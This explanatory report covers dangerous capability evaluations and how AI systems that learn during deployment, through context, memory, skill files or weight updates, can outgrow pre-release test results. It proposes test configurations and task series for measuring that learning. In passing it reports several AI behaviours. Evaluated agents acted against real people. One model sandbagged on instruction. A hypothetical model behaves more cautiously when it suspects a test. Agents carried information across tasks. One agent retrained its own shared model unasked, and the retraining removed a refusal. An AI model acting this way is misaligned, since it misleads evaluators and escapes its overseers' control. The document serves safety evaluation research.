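# Dangerous capability evaluations that measure learning during deployment

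## What a capability test assumes, and how deployed systems learn

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI companies run such tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. Most are snapshot evaluations, which score one fixed version of a system, with nothing carried over from one task to the next.

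Deployed AI systems are less fixed than a capability test assumes. A chatbot can keep notes about its user between conversations, and a coding agent can save instructions in files and read them the next day. At least one company adjusts its model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, several times a day based on user reactions. A system that gets better at ordinary work in these ways may also get better at dangerous work, and a score from before release will not show it. Research on measuring that improvement is new, and little of the published evidence comes from dangerous tasks.

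### Who runs the tests, and what hangs on them

An ordinary benchmark measures which tasks a model can do, but a dangerous capability evaluation must also estimate how much risk the model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this distinction as central to such evaluations.

Developers test their own models, and governments increasingly test them as well. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint study of a Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) included a benchmark of how often a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026)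 reported that the White House had settled a framework for similar tests of advanced American models, in which companies can choose whether to take part. The tests can themselves be dangerous, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents under evaluation acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that AISI introduced before resuming most of its testing.

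The consequences of a test result depend on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy or a regulation requires stronger safeguards. Most developers' policies define such levels and compare test results with them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the nonprofit evaluator METR. OpenAI's policy uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists four tests of laboratory knowledge for the High level in biology, each with an indicative pass mark derived from human experts. On a set of 322 virology questions, the experts averaged 22.1%, OpenAI set the pass mark at 31% (roughly the 80th percentile of experts), and Astra scored 55.78%. Astra passed three of the four tests after OpenAI adjusted for refusals, and the company treated the model as High.

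OpenAI relied less on pass marks when it judged cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a public exploit-writing benchmark. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws had appeared in the model's training, so it built a new set of 20 recent ones and also had experts direct the model against a hardened browser and operating system. An earlier assessment had found that Astra might reach the Critical level. While the new evidence came in, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks and strengthened the safeguards. It then concluded that Astra met the threshold, and at first it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

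Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 was a closer case. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it fell short of the next threshold, at which a model can substitute for rare expert talent. It held this view "with some uncertainty" and released a companion model, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as an earlier model. Learning after release matters most for a model this close to a threshold, because a modest gain could take it past a level it had not reached when tested.

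### The assumption behind a snapshot

Developers use these results in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that such arguments often rest on the premise that a model that does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. That inference is justified only if the testers drew out what the system could do and the deployed system is the same as the one they tested.

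In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Oxford AI researcher Fazl Barez uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to show how a deployed system can come to differ from the one that was tested. Under present practice, a company trains CodeBot, freezes its weights, has it evaluated and releases it. People use it for months while it stays the same. Eventually the company gathers their feedback, trains a second version and evaluates that. Each evaluation remains valid until a new version replaces the one that was tested.

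Now suppose that CodeBot's weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. The evaluators tested a model M, but users interact with M′, then M″, and so on. Before release, the evaluators found that CodeBot had only limited ability to help exploit known vulnerabilities. Over six months, security researchers discuss such vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and its knowledge of exploitation grows. The finding is now out of date, but there has been no new version to prompt a retest. CodeBot's refusals may weaken over the same period. Users who object to a refusal often have a good reason, so a system that learns from user satisfaction will gradually refuse less. CodeBot may also become more cautious when a prompt resembles a test, in which case later evaluations would measure only its behaviour under evaluation.

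Barez describes evaluations of such a system as having a half-life. The phrase is apt because a release decision based on the tester's report about M applies to whatever M turns into. Nobody has measured the half-life, though. CodeBot is a thought experiment and gives no estimate of how fast a real system would drift or in which direction. Barez argues that continuous testing would not fully solve the problem of outdated results, because the tests would become part of what the system learns from.

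### Four levels of learning

Continual learning is lasting change in a system's behaviour caused by its experience after release. CodeBot learns through its weights, but experience can also accumulate elsewhere, and each place where a system keeps it is called a learning channel. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into a frozen baseline and three levels of learning by what changes.

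| Level | What holds the experience | How long it lasts | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | It does not last | A translation tool that sends each sentence to a model as a separate request |
| In-context | The context window, meaning the text the model can read at once | Until the session ends | A chatbot that follows a correction made earlier in the same chat |
| Storage-based | An external store, such as saved memories or skill files | Across sessions | A chatbot that recalls, in a new chat, a preference from last week |
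| Parameter-based | The weights, or the way the system's parts connect | Across sessions, until something overwrites it | A coding model that updates on its users' reactions |

A product can combine several levels. A coding agent, for instance, may work through a long session and then write notes to a file. The stored notes may belong to one user, or the developer may pool what many users have taught the system, so that one person's corrections change the answers everyone gets.

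Let *z* be the system's state, which is everything inside it that can affect the next answer: the conversation so far, the stored notes and the weights. Given an input *x*, the system draws its output *y* from a distribution p(*y* | *z*, *x*), which gives the probability of each possible output. After each exchange, the state changes depending on the input, the output and any outside feedback. In a frozen system, the state stays at its starting value *z*₀, so the output probabilities depend only on *x*.

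A snapshot evaluation therefore estimates p(*y* | *z*₀, *x*) for a selection of dangerous inputs. A user who has worked with the system for a month gets outputs from p(*y* | *z*, *x*) for some later *z*. For example, an agent might fail to get a program through a company's build process on Monday, record what went wrong, and succeed on Friday with the same request. The weights and *x* are the same, and only the notes differ. The snapshot result still applies on Friday only if the two distributions stay close on the inputs that matter. Users also give a system different tasks and feedback, so a single release becomes many systems with separate histories. The result applies to all of them only if the distributions stay close for every state their experience can produce.

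Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do), rather than scoring its raw state, which is too large and differs too much between systems. They keep particular facts, such as a memorised password, separate from both, along with the permissions and tools available to the system. This distinction matters when testing for danger because an agent that gets better at finding passwords can use that skill elsewhere, whereas a single stored password only lets it into one account.

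Parameter-based learning has the fewest everyday examples. The closest may be Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the result. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

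Composer is a borderline case, because Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions that a developer chooses to release, along with one-off retraining by a user, and someone at Cursor still decides whether to release each version. But a five-hour cycle leaves little time for the weeks of expert testing that Astra went through, and the tests that fit did not catch every problem. At one point Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed this by monitoring the model, and they changed the reward. The task was harmless and the model's habits changed rather than its skill, but this is a real instance of the drift that Barez imagined.

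### What a snapshot can miss

A low score before release can understate a system's capabilities for reasons unrelated to learning. The remedies differ by cause, so an evaluator needs to distinguish the causes.

The model may already have had the ability without the test drawing it out. Evaluators call drawing out an ability elicitation, and refusals are a common obstacle. Astra scored 63.33% on one of OpenAI's biology tests, which has 60 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 80%. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90.00%. That is an upper bound, so Astra's true score could be above or below the pass mark. A model can also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%.

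Better tools, prompts and software for organising a model's work can also draw out ability. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, call the resulting improvement "systems gain". Their example is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Engineers supplied those tools, and Big Sleep did not have to learn anything during deployment to benefit from them.

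Users can also pay for better performance by buying more test-time compute, which is the computing, usually counted in tokens, that a system uses while working on a task. Goemans and colleagues call the improvement "inference gain". They cite a small open model, Qwen3-4B, that matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini when it used a technique for combining many attempts at an answer. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The improvement doesn't carry over to the next task, so the user has to pay for the extra computing again.

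Ability acquired from experience, by contrast, appears because the system has encountered relevant tasks, material or feedback since release and has kept something from them. The ability disappears if that stored information is deleted, and a fresh copy with the same weights and token budget does not have it. A test of learning during deployment has to isolate this ability.

Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. A debugger installed by an engineer is better equipment, but if an agent writes the same debugger after repeated failures and saves it for next time, the improvement came from experience. Reading a long history also uses tokens, so learning tends to come with extra computing, and separating their effects requires controls.

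Developers already concede that their scores are incomplete. OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and says that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, novel interactions, or different supporting software might raise the scores. It does not explicitly mention accumulated experience. This omission matters because the other factors can mostly be addressed by a more thorough initial test, but even a thorough initial test cannot reveal what a system learns in its third month of use.

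### Do fixed weights settle the matter?

A serious objection is that the weights of most products do not change as people use them, so the tested model may be the same as the deployed model and the problem may arise only in the future. Barez takes roughly this view. Barez sets aside memory features and document retrieval because they look up information without changing the model, and thinks continual learning at scale is still some way off for the most advanced models. Goemans and colleagues also list continual learning among the limits that may emerge in the coming years. They explain that it typically requires changing the weights, which often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it gains new ones.

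Pacchiardi and colleagues count context and memory as forms of continual learning that are already in wide use. Their definition is the better starting point for the narrow question of what a system can do. If an agent can complete an attack only with its notes, the danger is the same as if the knowledge were in its weights. A test that wipes the notes after every task therefore doesn't measure the system as people use it.

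The case so far rests more on reasoning than on data. For in-context learning, the documented changes that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite are losses. Accuracy declines as the context grows, and safety training becomes less effective over a long conversation. For stored memory and changing weights, they call similar failures plausible and cite analogous results from one-off retraining. None of these results measures a dangerous skill that a system gained through use.

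OpenAI's own products show why learning during deployment matters even when a model's weights stay fixed, though the evidence is hard to interpret. On 29 September 2026 the company launched dots, always-on agents that run on the existing Astra model, handle recurring work and follow up across email and other channels. OpenAI tested them on chains of office tasks in one persistent environment, where the limits on what the agent may do often change between tasks. With five tasks between the first and the last, graders flagged 8.6% of runs, mostly for moderate overstepping such as carrying information from one task into another. With ten in between, they flagged 19.7%, although the model was the same. But a longer chain gives the agent more chances to overstep, so much of the rise could have occurred without any change in its behaviour. The test also measured conduct rather than dangerous skill.

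Barez's distinction still matters for deciding what to do once a system has learned something harmful. An operator can delete a document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Those weights also hold the safety training, which further learning might overwrite. Memory is thus easier to inspect and undo, provided that the operator controls the store and can tell which entries matter. An attacker who keeps an agent's notes on a private machine has no reason to delete them. Barez also co-wrote, with twelve others, the paper that counts memory as learning. The two positions are compatible because whether experience has changed what a system can do is a separate question from whether anyone can reverse the change.

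## Choosing which kinds of learning to switch on in the test

Before choosing any tasks, an evaluator has to decide which ways of learning the tested system gets. The same model can run with an empty notes folder, with notes from a hundred earlier sessions, or inside a training pipeline that keeps changing its weights. Its score on the same dangerous task may differ between these setups. A low score is reassuring only if the system's future users cannot give it more ways to learn than the evaluator did.

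The natural starting point is to test the product as sold. According to the blog commentary *Claude’s memory is starting to feel a lot less optional* (claudenews, 2026), Anthropic gives consumers memory by default and shares it between Claude's chat and Cowork products. If that is right, a test of consumer Claude with memory off covers a setting that users would have to choose themselves.

Product settings are only a minimum, though. Companies that build on Claude through its API (the interface that outside software uses to call a model) can keep memory files on their own machines, whatever the consumer app does. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch on every learning channel.

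The developer's own staff may have more access than any customer, including to the model's weights and months of project notes. This matters most for tests of whether a model could speed up AI research. METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before release to judge whether it would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. It tested the model's capabilities on five tasks through the API over 10 business days. An agent can't build up months of experience in that time, but a developer could give the evaluator a copy of a memory store that its staff's agents had already filled.

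### The context window

During a session, the context window collects the user's requests, the model's output, tool results and any corrections. The model draws on this text whenever it produces more, without looking anything up. *Position* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) compares the context to human working memory, which is short-lived and limited in capacity.

In long sessions the context window fills up, and many products then use compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an industry overview, describes the summary as a lossy boundary, since any detail it omits is gone from the context. If an agent discovers in its second hour that a tool fails on certain machines, and the summary leaves this out, the agent may try the tool on those machines again in its fifth hour. The agent OpenClaw can reduce such losses by saving important information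 to memory files before it compacts.

A tester who sets a different context limit or compaction rule from the product's is testing a system that learns differently from the product. A larger context window is not always better, because models lose accuracy in long contexts.

### Notes and memory stores

Notes let a model use what it learned in one session in later ones. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a setup in which Claude automatically receives an instruction to check its memory folder before doing anything else. Claude requests a list of files, opens those that seem relevant, and starts work. While working, it can create, edit, rename or delete files. The customer's software carries out these operations and stores the files, which last until they are deleted.

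Unlike the context window, a folder that the model can read and write supports learning only if the model uses it. A model that never opens the folder learns nothing from it, and a tester who has only switched the feature on could mistake that for an inability to learn. The tester therefore needs a log of what the model read and wrote.

Notes can also pass between instances, meaning separate running copies of a system. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a developer can attach up to eight memory stores to a session in the company's hosted agent service. The developer might give each user a private store and let every agent read a common one. Agents can write to a store by default, but the developer can make it read-only. If many agents write to one store, a new agent may start with what hundreds of others have learned, so a test that gives it only a private store could understate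 what it can do.

The service keeps a permanent version of every change to a memory. Anthropic offers this for auditing and recovery, but an evaluator could also use it to restore the memory store as it stood after one week, one month and three months, and run the same dangerous capability test starting from each version.

Companies report large benefits from memory in ordinary work. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the Japanese company Rakuten credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors. This claim is a customer testimonial in a product announcement, with no baseline error rate or control group, so it shows little except that businesses already run agents with memory.

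### What models choose to write down

Anthropic's own experiments are more informative. *The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, 2026) covers knowledge Claude keeps between sessions and excludes weight changes, learning within a single conversation, and compaction. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (机器之心, 2026), a detailed account from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the experiments' designs and figures.

One experiment used a database task from Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark of how well agents use memory. Claude queried a database to answer each question, received the correct answer, and could then write a note in a memory folder to help with later questions. Each question began in a fresh session, and only the memory folder carried over.

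The models differed in how they handled their mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about what had gone wrong. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle of recording a failure, proposing an explanation, testing it, and saving the result as a rule. In most entries, it also stated how it knew the rule was right.

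The later Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also completed the cycle. They scored about the same as Opus 5 with memory but slightly higher without it, so their gain from memory was slightly smaller. Good note-taking doesn't always produce a large gain, because a stronger model may have less left to learn from a given task.

In another experiment, Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red with a memory folder that they could read and edit. Anthropic compared the folders after about 10,000 steps:

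| Model | Contents of the memory folder | Badges won (a measure of progress) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 413 files in 225 folders | 1 |
| Fable 5 | 9 files in 2 folders, plus one top-level file | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7, the older model, made a file for every battle, item and character it came across. The game kept changing, so these records went out of date, and the model spent more and more of its effort managing them. At one point it created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 left out whatever the screen already showed, such as its money and position, and kept plans, routes and rules it had worked out.

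The comparison cannot show how many of Fable 5's badges came from its notes, because Fable 5 is the stronger model overall and neither model was run without a memory folder. Some of the rules in those notes may also have been wrong. After failing seven times to catch an easy creature, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses, succeeded at once, and saved the new timing as a rule. That one success is weak evidence that timing mattered. The number of notes is therefore a poor measure of learning, and so is how confidently a model writes them.

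Instructions about memory also had large effects. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 benefited from a memory folder when told only that it was available. When Anthropic told them to record only failures, both lost most of the gain. Sonnet 4.6 needed more direction, since it read its notes before answering less than half the time without prompting. Telling it to read them first and to explicitly test its explanations almost doubled its score. Sonnet 5 read its notes first about nine times in ten without being asked.

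These tasks were harmless, but the same problem could affect tests of dangerous capabilities. One badly chosen sentence in the instructions can hide most of what a system can learn, and a determined user can try better wording. Evaluators therefore need to work at drawing out learning, as they do with existing abilities. At a minimum, they should test with the product's own memory instruction and at least one alternative, and publish the wording of each.

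### Reorganising memory between sessions

Some systems also work on their notes while nobody is using them, which developers call dreaming. ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's approach, describes a separate batch process in which agents review transcripts of past sessions, look for patterns and propose changes to memory. Agents in later sessions read the revised notes like any others. Whether the results stay private depends on whose transcripts the process reads and which store it writes to.

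The model may receive some of the revised notes without searching for them. According to 机器之心, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file at the start of each session. Text in that part of the file, including any errors, can therefore influence every session.

Dreaming can also remove errors. In Pokémon Red, Claude once recorded a landmark on the wrong side of a mountain. Because it relied on that note, it ended up back at an earlier part of the route three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran a dreaming pass on the same folder, in which Claude compared the note with the transcript and corrected the mistake. In a new run with the corrected notes, Claude reached the city. This is a single case, but it shows how a system can improve between two sessions without attempting anything new.

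A larger experiment measured how the benefit grows with more dreaming. Claude Opus 5 agents built a wiki from about 350,000 internal files belonging to a software company that Anthropic had bought. Anthropic then scored Claude's answers to 25 questions about the files. Using only the wiki, Claude met 13% of the grading criteria after 2 dreaming sessions and 48% after 128. With only an ordinary search tool, it met 53%. With both, it met 61% and saved about 20,000 tokens per question.

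The wiki therefore improved the performance of a system that could already search by about eight percentage points. An evaluator who compared it only with having no information at all would greatly overstate its benefit. Reorganising information can also fail. In a legal task, several agents overwrote each other's work in a shared table of contract terms, and a brief based on the resulting wiki covered only 41 of 57 graded facts.

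If the product runs a "dreaming" process overnight, the test has to run it at the same intervals. An evaluator who runs all the tasks in one afternoon would leave this process out, even with memory switched on.

### Skill files and tools that the agent makes

A skill file holds instructions for a type of task, and sometimes code. Kellogg (2026), in *Agent Memory Patterns*, recommends letting agents edit these files and use them to store experience, for example by writing up how they succeeded at the end of a long investigation. A short description of the skill stays in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every session, so the agent is more likely to open the full file at the right moment. The file lasts until someone changes it, and any agent that can read a copy can use it.

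An agent can also save code, which, unlike notes, spares it from working through the procedure each time. If it has struggled to log in to an unusual service, it can save a script that logs in and reuse it. Agents can also rewrite the software that organises their own work. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, an agent with basic coding tools edited its own system and raised its score from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The task was ordinary programming, so the result does not show that a dangerous skill would improve as much.

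Testers can accidentally let an agent learn from files left over from earlier tasks. An agent that works on a computer can leave a script in any folder it can write to, and if the tester reuses the machine, the agent may find the script during the next task. Turning off the memory feature does not prevent this. To rule out learning between tasks, testers need to start each task from a clean copy of the whole machine. If they want to allow it, they need to state what is kept from one task to the next.

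### Changes to the weights

A model can use what it has learned through weight changes without opening a file. The changes affect everyone whose requests go to that copy of the model, until further training overwrites them. In one commercial example, Cursor trains its coding model on a five-hour cycle and controls each update.

Researchers are working on systems that handle more of their own training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which a model writes its own training data and directions for updating its weights. Dorovatas and colleagues propose combining weight updates with memory. An agent would learn quickly by storing experiences and would occasionally train on them, so that general skills moved into the weights. A test that stopped before the training step would miss any learning from that step.

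An agent may also open this channel when nobody has asked it to. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from the AI security company Irregular, describes experiments that used a single open-weight model in two roles. One copy powered an application that translated plain requests into a made-up query language, and another powered a coding agent that maintained the application. At the start, the application got none of the test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training.

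The agent traced the fault to the shared model, trained that model further, and deployed the new version, which replaced the model behind both the application and future copies of the agent. Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed training even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

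Irregular also found side effects. An updated model could reproduce sensitive information without access to the original source, and in another demonstration the retraining removed a learned refusal. Irregular built the environment to make such changes possible, so the experiments do not estimate how often they happen in real companies. They also did not measure a gain in dangerous skill. But they show that an evaluator cannot rule out weight changes just because the developer has not planned any. Such changes are possible if the agent can access the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment. The tester should either block that access or compare the weights before and after the run.

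Channels can also reinforce each other. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* (2026), a collection of paper summaries, describes a system called SIA that updates both its model's weights and the software around the model. Together, the two kinds of update produced gains that neither produced alone, so testing each channel separately and adding up the gains could underestimate the total gain.

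### Feedback from physical experiments

Some dangerous work, especially in biology and chemistry, depends on the results of laboratory experiments. This feedback reaches the system through the channels already described. A person or an instrument reports the result, the report enters the context window, and the agent may save a lesson from it.

Tests made up of questions don't measure learning from experimental results. OpenAI's multiple-choice biology questions for Astra, for example, included no experiment whose result the model could learn from. Evaluators could study such learning more safely with a harmless laboratory procedure. The model suggests a change, trained staff decide whether to carry it out, and the model receives the result before making its next suggestion. A comparison run would withhold the results. The difference between the runs would show whether the model learns from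 physical feedback, but not whether this skill would carry over to a dangerous procedure.

### What developers disclose about their test settings

Published safety documents give some of the settings that an outside reader needs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity when given "the right tools and access". That condition does not specify whether the model had notes from earlier attempts. The gap matters less here than it would elsewhere, because Astra is already at the highest level in OpenAI's policy and memory could not raise it further.

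Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. In a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a variant with reduced safety training. Such choices help reveal abilities that a model already has, but they do not give the model experience to learn from.

Experience could affect the biological result in the same document. Anthropic kept Opus 5.5 below its threshold for help with novel weapons partly because the model still had several weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1. If practice and feedback reduce any of these weaknesses, a single round of testing will make the model look safer than it will be after months of use. Only a test with learning switched on can show whether this happens, and weaknesses that persist in such a test would strengthen the case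 for keeping the model below the threshold.

To make that possible for outside readers, a developer would need to state, for each dangerous capability test, which files survived between attempts, what the memory held at the start, how the instructions described the memory, whether it was reorganised offline, and whether other agents shared it.

### Selecting the configurations

Few evaluators can test every combination. They should prioritize two runs, one with the product's default settings and one with the strongest set of channels that a user or staff member could realistically assemble. Each needs a matching run in which the tester wipes everything after each task. If the strongest configuration shows a worrying gain, the evaluator can then remove one channel at a time to find the source.

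| Configuration | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Clean machine and empty context for every task | What the system can do without earlier experience | Any learning between tasks |
| One long session with no saved files | Learning from feedback during the session | Whether the skill outlasts the session |
| Private notes kept between sessions | What one user's agent can build up | The effect of pooling many users' experience |
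| Private notes with offline reorganisation | What the system can do once it has corrected and linked its notes | How much the reorganisation added, unless there is also a run with notes alone |
| A store that several agents share | Whether one agent's experience helps another | What a single agent would have learned by itself |
| Editable skill files and tools | Whether saved procedures and code raise ability | What expert engineers could add by hand |
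| Weight updates | Lasting changes in the model, including lost refusals | Which experience caused a particular change |

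## Building a series of tasks in which learning can show

A memory folder is useful to an agent only if its earlier tasks are relevant to its later ones, so the evaluator has to design a series of tasks in which experience can help. Ordinary benchmarks rarely provide such a series because their designers choose varied, independent items, so that a single score covers a wide field and no item reveals the answer to another.

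Suppose a benchmark contains 100 software flaws in 100 unrelated programs. An agent that works through them in order learns a good deal about each program but never sees that program again. It might also pick up general habits of searching for flaws, but a strong model already has most of these from training. Its scores will probably stay flat, and the evaluator won't know whether the agent is unable to learn or had nothing to learn that would help on later tasks.

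*AGENTCL*, by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, compared two kinds of task series in coding, research and language reasoning. The researchers designed the controlled series so that partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier tasks would be useful later. This series separated memory designs more clearly than the naive series, which had no such guarantee and did little to distinguish them. In the naive series, memory often brought only limited gains and could even make agents worse.

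An evaluator who used only a naive series could wrongly conclude that memory adds little to what an agent can do. If the evaluator runs both series and the agent improves in the controlled one but not in the naive one, the improvement probably came from the reusable material and not from getting used to the format of the test.

### Three admission criteria

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) sets three criteria for admitting a series of tasks to its benchmark. The database task in Anthropic's memory experiments comes from this benchmark.

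- Headroom: every system should start well below the best achievable score, because it lacks knowledge that is specific to the task and that general training does not supply.
- Shared latent structure: the episodes (single attempts at a task, with whatever feedback follows) have something in common that nobody tells the agent but that it can work out, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of an opponent.
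- A learning mechanism: earlier episodes produce observations, such as error messages or failed tests, that help with later ones.

A series that lacks headroom, shared structure or useful feedback can make a capable learner look like a poor one. If the tasks are too easy, a strong model scores near the maximum from the start and has little room to improve. If they share no structure or give no useful feedback, its scores stay flat however good its memory is. Feedback can come from the task materials instead of a score. In the benchmark's epidemiology series, the agent is never told how well it did and has to check each new study against the earlier ones.

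These criteria allow reusing old items that are related, but not stringing together independent ones. The benchmark's coding series consists of 19 issues from SWE-bench, nine from one Python project and then ten from another. Asawa and colleagues took each group from a period of at most a year, so the repairs often involve the same modules and test commands. An agent that remembers where the core code is can finish later repairs in fewer steps. However, both projects are public, so a model may already know them from training, which would leave less room for improvement.

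### Forty questions about an unfamiliar database

In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and their reviews. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0.

Asawa and colleagues left room for improvement by making the database hard to read. They shortened the column names, so that "price" became "prc", and stored electronics prices in whole cents but other prices in dollars. Electronics has no table of product attributes, so a query that works for office products may fail there. They also added misleading data, such as an outdated average rating that exists for only 30% of office products. A model cannot know these quirks in advance, but they hold across many questions.

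The eighth question is how many verified purchases the electronics data contains. An agent that has already noted the right table and knows that the column "vrf" marks a verified purchase needs one query and scores 14/15, or about 0.93. An agent that starts from nothing needs two or three queries to rediscover those facts, and scores 0.80 if it uses three.

The official maximum score is 1.0, which requires answering every question without any queries. But no agent can count the purchases without a query, so the practical ceiling for this question is about 0.93. To report how much of the possible improvement a system achieved, an evaluator needs a ceiling that some agent could reach. For the benchmark's poker series, Asawa and colleagues estimated one by simulating an expert player who knew the opponent's strategy but not the hidden cards.

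After question 20, a migration makes some of the agent's knowledge false. It puts updated electronics prices in a new column but leaves the old column in place, so an agent that relies on its notes can write a query that runs without an error but returns an outdated price. The migration also renames the table of attributes for musical instruments, removes some of its rows, and adds a replacement table.

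The migration shows whether an agent checks its notes or only accumulates them. Asawa and colleagues found that frontier systems often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. This matters for dangerous capabilities because real targets change too. An agent whose skill at attacking a network consists of memorised facts will lose much of that skill when the defenders reorganise the network.

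### Freezing what the agent has learned

In the database series, the agent learns and takes the test at the same time. A rising score could therefore come from a lesson that applies widely or from a fix that works only on very similar questions. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two possibilities by dividing its series into an acquisition phase and a test phase.

The 180 tasks form 30 families, each with six tasks that call for the same underlying procedure. The first three tasks are for learning, and present a basic case, a case that exposes a missing step, and a case that looks different but works the same way. After an attempt, a separate model call can use the feedback and a summary of the attempt to write or revise a skill file.

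Lei and colleagues then freeze the skill library, so the agent can read it but not change it. One test task requires the skill as an unstated part of a broader request, another has a shortcut that would pass a superficial check, and the last requires several skills at once. The agent also repeats the three learning tasks with the frozen library, which shows whether the skills at least help with the tasks they came from.

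When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own skills, its success rate on the learning tasks rose from 38.9% to 44.4%, and to 48.9% when it repeated those tasks. But its success rate on the test tasks fell from 37.8% to 32.2%. That drop is five tasks out of 90, so it is weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign of a reusable skill. Improvements on the test tasks were similarly unreliable across ten models.

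Agents often did better with condensed records of their earlier attempts than with the skill files based on them. An evaluator who supplies only the skill files could therefore underestimate what an agent can do with its old logs.

### Puzzles that come back

A stored rule can be useful without making the agent any better at new problems. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measures the two effects separately with ARC puzzles, in which a solver works out the rule that turns one grid into another. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge.

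The series has 200 episodes built from 25 rules. Each rule appears eight times, in bursts separated by gaps of about 30 episodes. The grid is new every time, so the agent can reuse a rule it remembers but not an answer. The agent receives one penalty point for each worked example it requests and one for each wrong answer. If it fails the puzzle, its penalty is the full budget of 16 points.

Lenton and colleagues then freeze the system and give it two tests, one with 100 new grids for the 25 familiar rules and another with 100 unfamiliar rules. They compare its spending with that of the same system when it starts every episode without memory. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the results were:

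| What the system kept | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in an off-the-shelf agent | None measurable | None measurable |
| A stored program for each rule | 65% | None measurable |
| Weight changes from imitating a stronger model | 57% | 29% |

A test with only familiar rules would have ranked the stored programs first, although they did not help with new problems. This matters in a dangerous domain because an attacker who moves to a new target needs the kind of skill that a test with new problems measures.

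The result for weight changes calls for some caution because the training relied on a stronger model as a teacher, and part of what Qwen learned was how to operate the agent software. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles inside that software and 31 outside it. After training, it solved 47 to 52, so it had also improved at the puzzles themselves. Most of the experiments used fairly small models on the easiest version of the benchmark.

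The notes failed partly because the agent software often did not show the model the rule it needed. Another model, GLM-5.3 Flash, recorded a rule for every puzzle, but the software displayed only six memory entries per episode and selected them before it had any information about which puzzle was coming. It displayed the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle returned.

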